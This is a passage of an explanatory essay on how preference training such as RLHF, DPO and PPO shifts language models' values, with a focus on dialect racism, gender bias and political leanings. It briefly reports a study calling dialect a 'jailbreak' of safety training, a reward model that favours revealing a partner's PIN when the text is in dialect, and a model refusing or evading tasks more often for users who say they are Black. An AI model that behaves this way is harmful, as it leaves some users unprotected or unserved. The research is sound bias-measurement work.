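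So the figures for racism are probably weak evidence about whether RLHF can change a model's values on that topic. But a procedure that worked for abortion and gender did not work for racism when the researchers only swapped the topic word in the same templates. The claim that the method works for any value "without modification" may be true of the training algorithm, even if researchers still have to redesign the data and the test.

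PPO barely moved this model in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues blame the penalty for straying from the starting model, and they found that the model moved further when they reduced it. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had much larger effects on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca. There, it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points when opposing answers were preferred. (The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on Alpaca, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.)

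The difference may arise because PPO learns from answers the model writes itself. If the model nearly always declines to take sides, the reward model has few opinionated answers to reward. DPO doesn't have this problem because it learns from pairs of answers that someone else has already written. A model fine-tuned on Alpaca expresses more opinions before PPO starts, so PPO has more opinionated answers to learn from.

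The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, also differed. It was 20 times larger for DPO than for PPO or SimPO because the researchers followed the recommended settings for each algorithm. SimPO also changed the model less than DPO did, raising support for immigration by 15 points and, when the labels were reversed, opposition by only 2. Some of the apparent difference between algorithms may therefore come from the learning rate. Even so, a developer who used PPO with the usual settings would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the value could not be changed.

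### What the model would have said anyway

The formula for the best policy implies that the starting model should matter. In the earlier example, with β at 1, a 9-to-1 preference among raters raised the fair answer's share from 40% to 86%. If the model instead starts out giving the fair answer once in a thousand times, the same preference multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:999 to 9:999, and the share rises from 0.1% to only about 0.9%.

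| Starting share of the fair answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Two developers could therefore use the same raters, comparisons and code, and get one model that is fair 86% of the time and another that is almost never fair.

Setting β low may not be enough to bring a model close to the optimum, despite the figures in the right-hand column. Liu and Bhatia both used DPO with β at 0.1, where the starting share should hardly matter, and most of their models still ended up well short of the optimum. The penalty can't explain that shortfall. It seems more likely that training stopped long before the optimum, or that the models didn't fully extend what they had learned to new questions. Either way, the formula is a poor guide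 to how far a real model will move at low β, so a developer has to measure it.

DPO can also make both answers less likely, because its loss depends only on their relative likelihood and falls as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers that nobody compared. Training on a comparison may therefore have effects that its label doesn't suggest if neither answer resembles what the model would normally say.

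Researchers can observe this in a complete system, Olmo 3, because its makers have published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured how the values of the 7-billion-parameter version changed from stage to stage. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatic graders, had relatively little effect.

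Fine-tuning does not fully settle a model's values. Olmo's ordinary DPO data changed its values, in a direction its developers presumably didn't intend. Sun and colleagues could predict these changes without training anything, by comparing the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers with its activity on examples of each value. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.741 with the real ones.

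They then found that most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests after DPO. A model can express many of the values on their list, such as respect for intellectual property, by refusing, so a drop in refusals lowered all of those values together. This is a reason for caution about any experiment that counts dozens of values, because 49 training runs, each named for a different value, might have produced fewer than 49 distinct changes in behaviour.

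One of two smaller experiments on label flipping trained Olmo on 16,000 of its DPO comparisons, first with the original labels and then with the labels reversed. The reversed labels, which favoured refusing, produced the larger change. The answers in the comparisons were the same both times, so the likely reason is that fine-tuning had already taught the model to refuse, and reinforcing that habit was easier than undoing it.

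In the other experiment, they trained Olmo on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and it became less safe. The preferred answers in that collection are safer than the rejected ones, but older and weaker models wrote both, and even the preferred answers were often much worse than what Olmo would have said. Training on them therefore moved Olmo towards worse answers than its own. A set of comparisons that once made a model more harmless can apparently make a later model more harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the values are simply in the data.

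Supervised fine-tuning seems to matter just as much in at least one commercial system. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes an experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team took versions that had been through only the initial training on text, fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual examples and skipped all the later stages. These models scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. Google DeepMind did not expect this, and cautions that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. But it means that people who attribute a chatbot's behaviour to RLHF may sometimes be wrong about which stage of training produced it.

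### "Freedom" and "love"

The starting model can also influence the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model by training a language model to output a score, so it begins with whatever associations the language model had. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of these associations in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

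The researchers asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work had found that, of two reward models the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favoured variants of "Freedom".

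The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. The difference is one of degree, though, because even the Llama models had more relationship words than achievement words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged 5 and 0.

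Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models. Before any preference training, Llama already gave relatively higher probabilities to the achievement words, and Gemma to the relationship words. In all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love".

To see whether training would remove the difference, the researchers built reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a second collection, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data generally left a smaller gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together.

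That was not enough for every pair. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards relationship words even more than the Gemma ones did, and after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both of the others. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons. This is a less fair test, because the team used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

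This influence is harder to remove than the one in the formula for the best policy. Lowering β weakens the starting model's pull on the policy, but it also makes the policy follow the reward model more closely, including any leanings the reward model has inherited. DPO has no separate reward model, but it relies on the same sort of network to generalise from old prompts to new ones, so it may well have a similar problem.

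It isn't clear how much this would matter to chatbot users. The tests used one-word answers to odd questions, and the researchers did not train chatbots with their reward models. A model that ranks "freedom" as the greatest thing ever might give much the same advice about a divorce as one that ranks "love" first.

The 100,000 figure comes from two collections of general comparisons between better and worse answers, so it shouldn't be read as the number needed to change a value. The comparisons weren't chosen to set freedom against love, and most of them presumably involved neither. Bhatia and colleagues changed a model's stance on abortion almost completely with fewer than 10,000 comparisons covering all 11 topics, because the two answers in every pair took opposing positions on the point at issue. The experiments measured different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they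 suggest that a starting model's leanings survive mainly where the comparisons don't address them. A developer can write comparisons that oppose a known leaning, but will probably release the model with any leaning they haven't noticed, since no set of comparisons covers every value a language model might have picked up from its training text.

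## Racism and gender as test cases: what models say and what they associate

A model can speak respectfully about a group when a prompt names it, yet treat the group's members worse when the prompt only hints at it through cues such as a person's dialect or first name. Bias that appears when the group is named, as in a question about Black people, is overt, and bias that appears only through indirect cues is covert. If preference training reduces only overt bias, it has changed little beyond the visible expression of a value. Critics who think RLHF teaches only narrow habits would expect that result.

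### Matched-guise probing

In a matched-guise test, which psychologists introduced in 1960, people hear the same message in two languages or accents and judge the speakers. Since only the language or accent changes, differences in their judgements reflect attitudes towards people who speak each way. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test for language models. They paired tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with versions in Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". Its standard version begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real".

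The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as one saying that a person who says this "tends to be", and recorded how probable the model made each of a list of adjectives as the next word. The prompt never mentions race. The association score of an adjective x is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}$$

where n is the number of pairs, a_i is the prompt with tweet i in African American English, and s_i is the prompt with the standard version. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the first version of a tweet and 0.2% after the second. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If a second pair produces equal probabilities, its logarithm is zero and the average is about 0.35. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with African American English, and a negative score means the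 opposite. Because the score is a ratio, an adjective can't score highly just by being a common word.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs and several prompt wordings, since small changes in wording can affect a model's predictions. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This version is more realistic, because people who speak differently often talk about different things, but it can't separate the effects of dialect and topic. To measure overt bias, they used prompts that described people as Black or white.

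### What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The adjectives came from surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. When the prompt named race, GPT-4's strongest associations with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect differed, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

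Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. Hofmann and colleagues asked models to judge defendants on a single statement, which was one of the tweets and had nothing to do with a crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose statement was in African American English and 62.1% of the others. For first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively.

To estimate the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored each adjective using people's ratings, from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). They also measured how much more strongly a model associated Black people with the stereotypes of 1933 than with the other adjectives.

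| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourability of the top five adjectives, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability of the top five adjectives, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of the 1933 stereotypes, race named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of the 1933 stereotypes, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. I would say only that the training improved what the model said about Black people and did little to change what it associated with the dialect. The gap between overt and covert bias grew because the overt associations improved. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, including more training on computer code, so we can't be certain from this comparison what human feedback did.

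### Training a model and measuring it again

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training models themselves and measuring them before and after. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, using DPO, the related algorithm ORPO, and RLOO. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward-model score with the average score of the others.

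None of the three algorithms changed the overall pattern of covert associations much. Like the original Llama 3, the trained models linked both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Their overt associations changed more, but when the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives still had a negative average rating in every model.

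Barnhart and colleagues also ran DPO on Mistral, which is another open model, and on Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. The table gives the average change in the adjectives' association scores after DPO, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how much the change varied between adjectives.

| Model | Covert, matched tweets | Covert, unrelated tweets | Overt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
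| Llama 3 | 0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.026 ± 0.201 | −0.365 ± 0.232 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned first | 0.053 ± 0.005 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.028 ± 0.007 | −0.116 ± 0.029 |

The 0.175 for Llama 3 reflects little change in how the model characterises the speakers. It makes each adjective about 19% more likely after African American English, relative to the standard version, but nearly all the adjectives, compliments and insults alike, moved by the same amount. With unrelated tweets, the average hardly moved, but individual adjectives moved almost as unevenly as when the prompt named race. "Covert bias did not change" is therefore a fair summary of the overall pattern, but not of each separate association.

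Fine-tuning a model before preference training made both overt and covert bias much harder to shift. The average change in overt bias fell from 0.365 to 0.032, and the change in covert bias on matched tweets fell from 0.175 to 0.053. This matters in practice because developers nearly always fine-tune first.

Training for three times as long made little difference, and neither did using two other sets of comparisons. Almost every model still linked African American English with less prestigious jobs when the tweets were unrelated. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training than the researchers could carry out, came closest to treating all adjectives alike on matched tweets. But it linked almost all of them with Standard American English, which is hard to interpret because it applies equally to positive and negative adjectives.

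These experiments don't show that preference training can't remove dialect prejudice. The comparisons were about general helpfulness and harmlessness, and Barnhart and colleagues say nobody should have expected such data to remove covert bias completely. They also used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that their training settings may not have been the best.

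Barnhart and colleagues made one attempt with dialect data. They used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of Anthropic's comparisons into African American English, then trained Llama 3 on either the translations alone or an equal mix of translations and originals. With unrelated tweets, the adjectives' average association with African American English rose by 0.257 after training on the translations alone and by 0.143 after training on the mix. The general pattern stayed the same, though the researchers suggest that longer training of this kind might change the biases.

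This is only a partial test because translating a comparison doesn't change its subject. A comparison about whether to help with a burglary is still about burglary in the dialect. Training on translated comparisons can familiarise a model with the dialect, but it doesn't directly train the model to judge the dialect's speakers as favourably as anybody else.

### Reward models that mark down dialect

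Preference training could add to the problem if the reward model gives lower scores to text in the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from a standard benchmark. The study used software to rewrite the prompts and answers with the grammar and spelling of African American English, then checked whether each reward model still scored the right answer higher than the wrong one.

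All 17 reward models were less accurate on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English. The average drop was four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the texts were in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave the PIN as "1234" when they were in African American English.

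All 17 reward models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is a moderate to large gap. Even when the user wrote in African American English, every model scored a reply in mainstream English higher.

The evidence from text that people wrote is much weaker. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally receive, so Mire and colleagues gave more weight to the comparisons that used text rewritten by software. But speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of some of the software's output at only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may partly have penalised awkward writing.

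How a fair reward model should treat dialect is also unclear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot that used standard English more than one that used their dialect. A reward model that prefers replies in standard English may sometimes match what these users want, but one that becomes worse at recognising a safe answer when the dialect changes is much harder to defend.

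### Naming a group, or only hinting at it

Training does not always make a model treat people better when the prompt names their group. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user claimed to be Black, white or Singaporean. In others, the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

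Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, and it rarely refused users who wrote in dialect. Answers to users who wrote in dialect were also slightly more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías infer that safety training makes models sensitive to words that name a group but not to dialect, so dialect works as a "jailbreak".

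The counts suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the difference comes from users stating an identity, whatever the dialect. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It evaded the task 630 times when users claimed to be Black, 116 times when they wrote in African American English, and 95 times when they wrote in standard English and stated no identity. The experiment also used only one fixed instruction per dialect, and it tested only finished models, so it can't show what preference training contributed.

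*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports another exception to the pattern that Hofmann and colleagues found. Models usually showed more bias when a prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when it contained the dialect itself. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional German speech. If so, training reduces even overt bias only for the groups that developers target.

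*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after all its post-training. When the model was asked whether it agreed that black was related to a revolver or to guilt, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When it was asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50% on the pairing task.

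The explanation seems to be that "black" is also a colour. Measurements of internal activity in a smaller Llama 3 suggested that the trained model represented the words as colours in the pairing task, while the original represented both meanings. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained 70-billion-parameter model's score fell to 38.5%, so an indirect cue doesn't always get past the training. Much of the "implicit racism" in the pairing task may therefore be an association with a colour, though it could still do harm where a writer meant race.

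### Whether gender behaves like race

In early tests of gender and other stereotypes, InstructGPT did not improve significantly on Winogender or CrowS-Pairs after training on comparisons that weren't aimed at stereotypes. Winogender tests whether a model links pronouns with occupations, and CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype. An unbiased model should give both versions about the same probability. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT favoured one version more strongly, whether or not it was the stereotyped one.

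Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, measured explicit and implicit bias while training two small Llama 3.2 models with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Every 100 steps, they tested the models for stereotypes about gender, race, age and disability. To test implicit bias, they gave a model ten words, such as five men's names and five women's, and had it choose one to pair with "career" and one to pair with "family". To test explicit bias, they asked whether it agreed with the stereotype. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range. On this evidence, gender and race respond to general harmlessness training in much the same way.

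The same tests on six finished models from 2023 and 2024 show a difference. A score of 1 means the model gave the stereotyped answer every time.

| Model | Race, implicit | Race, explicit | Gender and jobs, implicit | Gender and jobs, explicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
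| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

A model that picked two of the ten words at random would score 0.28 on the implicit test. One that always took a word from each group, but assigned them at random, would score 0.5. The scores for race all lie in or very near that range, so they are not evidence of an implicit stereotype. The scores for gender and jobs are far above it. In the explicit test, several models also agreed with gender stereotypes a quarter to half of the time. This agreement may be weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the job pairs came from American employment statistics, and a model that agrees that people associate men with a mostly male job may be reporting a fact.

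Reward models also behave differently on race and gender. All 17 that Mire and colleagues tested gave lower scores to text rewritten in African American English, but *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five strong reward models differed in the direction of their gender bias. One of them was almost unbiased on Winogender but had the strongest preference of the five for gender-stereotyped sentences on another test, StereoSet, which a developer who checked only Winogender would have missed.

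The clearest evidence on gender bias at each stage of training comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026). The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write thousands of short stories about people in 15 occupations. For half of the stories, the prompt stated the person's gender, and for the rest, the model had to choose it.

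When the model chose a character's gender, training made it write about women more often. Compared with the original model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning with automatic graders. If half the original model's characters had been women, the share would have risen to about 70%, 73% and 76% respectively. Except in the most heavily male jobs, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest. The original model's associations of some jobs with women more than others persisted after training.

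Nobody seems to have intended this. In the fine-tuning data, words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the original model couldn't follow instructions and needed a different format. But the later stages used the same prompts as the fine-tuned model, and DPO still raised the odds by a fifth.

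When the prompt stated the gender, training made stories about men clearly more varied in content. For stories about women, the increase was smaller after fine-tuning and no longer significant after DPO. A reader couldn't detect this difference from any single story, since each could be respectful.

So preference training can move a covert gender default, at least a little, even when nobody intends it. The underlying stereotypes seem harder to move. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 versions of various models saved during training. In a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of the initial training on text, as the model learned which words occur together. Later training, including DPO, changed the overall level little. They conclude that developers need to intervene during the initial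 training, but this goes further than their evidence, because they tested ordinary post-training, not post-training aimed at stereotypes.

### Politics inside the model

If a model's words change but its associations don't, the old associations must still be in the network. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for such associations about American party politics in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best sampled answers and DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

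In earlier work on the trained model, Tam fed it 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and recorded the activity at one of its 32 layers. A simple statistical classifier found a direction in that activity that separated the parties. It scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 93% of the time. A model that answers neutrally can therefore still clearly represent the difference between the parties.

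Tam then had both versions of the model complete 84 unfinished sentences. The original often took a side. For example, it called "Medicare for All", a plan for public health insurance, a disaster for the American people, while the trained model described the proposal neutrally. The trained model's internal scores along the partisan direction also varied less, with a range of 0.40 compared with 1.75 for the original.

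To test what drove the answers, Tam picked out narrower patterns of activity, such as one that responded to attacks on President Biden, and strengthened them while the models wrote. With that pattern strengthened, the original model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the trained model still described them in balanced terms. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its link to what the model writes.

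"Cut" is probably too strong. In the earlier work, strengthening the whole partisan direction made the trained model produce partisan text, so the link was weaker but still there. The comparison with the original model is also inexact, because the classifier learned the direction from the trained model and its scores may not measure partisanship in the original. And the experiment can't separate the effect of DPO from that of fine-tuning.

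A model needs this structure for some legitimate tasks, such as summarising Republican and Democratic arguments fairly or recognising a racial stereotype in a user's essay. The risk is that knowledge the model has been trained not to use in ordinary conversations may still affect its answers in situations the training didn't cover, as seems to have happened with dialect in GPT-3.5.

### Patterns that no single answer shows

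Ordinary preference training is poorly suited to finding this kind of bias, because a rater sees only one prompt and two answers to it. Suppose a man writes in African American English to ask what job would suit him, and the model suggests cook in one answer and security guard in the other. Both suggestions are reasonable. The model is biased because it would have suggested economist if he had written the same message in standard English, but the rater never sees that answer. A fair model could give the same two answers and receive the same rating.

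Reading more answers helps only if there are very many. It would take about 800 verdicts for each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between conviction rates of 68.7% and 62.1% at the usual 5% significance level. Raters who each judge a few dozen unrelated answers will not notice the difference, however carefully they read.

Defenders of the general view can reply that a rater doesn't have to notice the pattern if a developer has already measured it. The developer can send the model the same request in standard English and in African American English. The comparison for the African American English prompt would then mark the model's answer to the standard version as better than its answer to the dialect version. Each comparison still concerns one prompt, so DPO needs no change, although equal treatment is a target for many answers together and fits awkwardly into a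 formula that scores them one at a time.

Some evidence suggests that targeted data would work. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes models that signed their answers with names typical of different genders or races, and used each group of names equally often before preference training. When the comparisons favoured one group, DPO training introduced that bias in every model and setting tested. A modified version of DPO removed most of it. The names were markers in the text and did not measure prejudice, but the result shows that preference training can shift a racial or gender cue when the comparisons contain a consistent signal about it.

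Sun and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on only 431 examples, in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" received answers about race. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. It cut the model's biased pairings from 97.3% to about 42% and also reduced explicit bias. But when the researchers adjusted all the layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 17% of the time, up from under 1%. Adjusting only the earlier layers kept that figure below 4%.

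Prejudice triggered by dialect may be harder to remove than prejudice triggered by names or single words, because dialect cues run through a whole message. None of these teams trained a model on comparisons aimed at dialect prejudice and then repeated the matched-guise test. Anyone who tries this will have to choose the raters carefully. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more dialect bias when they rate two versions of a tweet together than when they rate each alone, so an AI rater could put back some of the prejudice that the comparisons were meant to remove.

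## Targets about many answers at once, or people who disagree

In two cases, better comparisons may not be enough and developers may have to change the algorithm. The first is when a target, such as balance between the sexes, can only be judged across many answers. The second is when raters disagree and the developer wants the model to respect more than one side.

### An even split between "she" and "he"

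Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time, and a developer wants an even split. Raters have no preference between the two sentences, so each wins half of the comparisons and the reward model scores them equally. In the formula for the best policy, equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so the split stays at 90 to 10 however many comparisons the developer collects.

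For an even split, the reward for "he" must be higher by a gap g that multiplies its odds by nine:

$$e^{\,g/\beta} = 9, \qquad g = \beta \ln 9 \approx 2.2\,\beta$$

The Bradley–Terry formula produces that gap only if raters prefer "he" 90% of the time with β at 1, or about 55.5% of the time with β at 0.1. These percentages depend on the starting model and the penalty, not on what anyone thinks of the two sentences. If the model had started with "she" 80% of the time, the figure for β at 0.1 would be 53.5%. The model may call an engineer "he" by default, in which case raters would have to prefer "she".

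The target is also easy to overshoot. With β at 0.1, a 60% preference for "he" multiplies its odds by about 58, and the model ends up writing "he" 86.5% of the time. For the model to write "he" between 45% and 55% of the time, the preference would have to be between 55% and 56%. Measuring the preference that precisely would take about 38,000 verdicts on this one prompt.

### Making the share part of the training

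In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set a target for the share of a model's outputs that have a given property. They started with a version of GPT-2 trained to write Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, and the researchers' target was 50%.

They used no raters. They gave each text x a label φ(x), which was 1 if the text was about a woman and 0 if not. Then they looked for the distribution closest to the starting model among all those in which the label averages 0.5. The solution is

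$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

This is the same as the best policy in RLHF when β is 1 and every biography of a woman gets a reward of λ. In RLHF, the raters' choices determine that reward, but here a program sets it by drawing many biographies from the starting model, giving those about women a weight of e^λ, and adjusting λ until they carry half of the total weight. If 7.4% of the starting model's biographies are about women, λ is about 2.5.

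The training step also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards high scores. Khalifa and colleagues trained their model to imitate the target distribution. They could calculate how likely one text was relative to another under that distribution, but they couldn't draw samples from it. So they drew texts from a stand-in model, gave more weight to those that were more likely under the target than under the stand-in, and trained the new model on the weighted texts. Whenever the new model came closer to the target than the stand-in was, it replaced the stand-in.

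The share of women rose to about 36%, a large change but well short of half. (The paper gives 35.6% in one place and 36.7% in another.) When the researchers also required every biography to be about a scientist, 75% were about scientists and 29% about women.

Scoring answers one at a time also does nothing to discourage repetition. Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with PPO plus the usual penalty on a simpler target, writing very positive sentences. Among 10,000 samples, PPO produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times. Each copy received the full reward because it was positive. The best policy would have kept the starting model's variety among positive sentences, so PPO evidently ended up far from it.

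In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested DPO with an even split between men and women as the target. They used four open models and 39 occupations, with 100 responses for each occupation. The error is the average distance from the target share, so a model that writes about only one sex in each occupation has an error of 0.5.

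| Method | Range of errors |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.25–0.36 |
| Telling the model the target split | 0.20–0.41 |
| DPO | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples | 0.05–0.09 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.05–0.10 |

Telling the model the split didn't reliably help, probably because a model answering one request has no record of its answers to the others. DPO did worse than no training. Half of its comparisons favoured a man and half a woman, so in theory they should have cancelled out and left the model unchanged. All eight DPO results were exactly 0.500, which suggests that something in the set-up drove the models to an extreme, so the results may not be typical of DPO.

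With the new method, the model first produces a marker for "male" or "female" and then writes a matching answer. One part of the loss trains the model to produce the markers in the target proportions, and another trains it to follow the marker. But plain supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples did about as well, with each method scoring better on four of the eight tests. A developer who wants an even split may therefore do best to skip preference training and fine-tune the model on balanced examples.

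Someone still has to choose the target share. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) describes another modified loss, which can target either rough equality (45% to 55%) or a profession's actual share of women. It also isn't obvious which direction to correct in. Gadhia and colleagues found that Olmo 3, before any post-training, overrepresented women relative to American employment statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations. Rewarding "she" to correct a presumed bias towards men would have moved the model further from those statistics.

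### When 60% of raters prefer one answer

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With β at 0.5 it gives A 69% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 98% of the time. With no penalty, even a 51% majority would let A replace B completely.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They point out that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Their remedy is to replace the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises

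$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(y')}}$$

The result no longer depends on the starting model. With two possible answers, a 60% preference for one means the trained model gives that answer 60% of the time, and equal rewards for "she" and "he" produce an even split.

The new objective causes trouble with real text because nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, and the objective no longer steers the model away from them. Perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29%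 on one model and 41% on another. It also had the unintended effect of more than doubling the length of the first model's answers.

The method also treats each wording as a separate answer, so rewarding sentences equally may not produce "she" and "he" equally often. If the model has three equally good sentences with "she" and one with "he", equal rewards produce "she" 75% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies, which voting theorists call clones, among the problems that alignment training shares with voting.

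Matching the raters' preferences isn't always desirable, either. If one rater in ten prefers a racist joke to a harmless one, a model that matches those preferences will tell the racist joke a tenth of the time. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on questions with no single correct answer, but people who disagree about racism often disagree about which questions those are.

### Training for the worst-off group

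When groups of raters want different things, a single reward model learns a weighted average of their preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that this must leave some groups with a worse model than one trained for them alone. Their lower bound on a group's loss has the form

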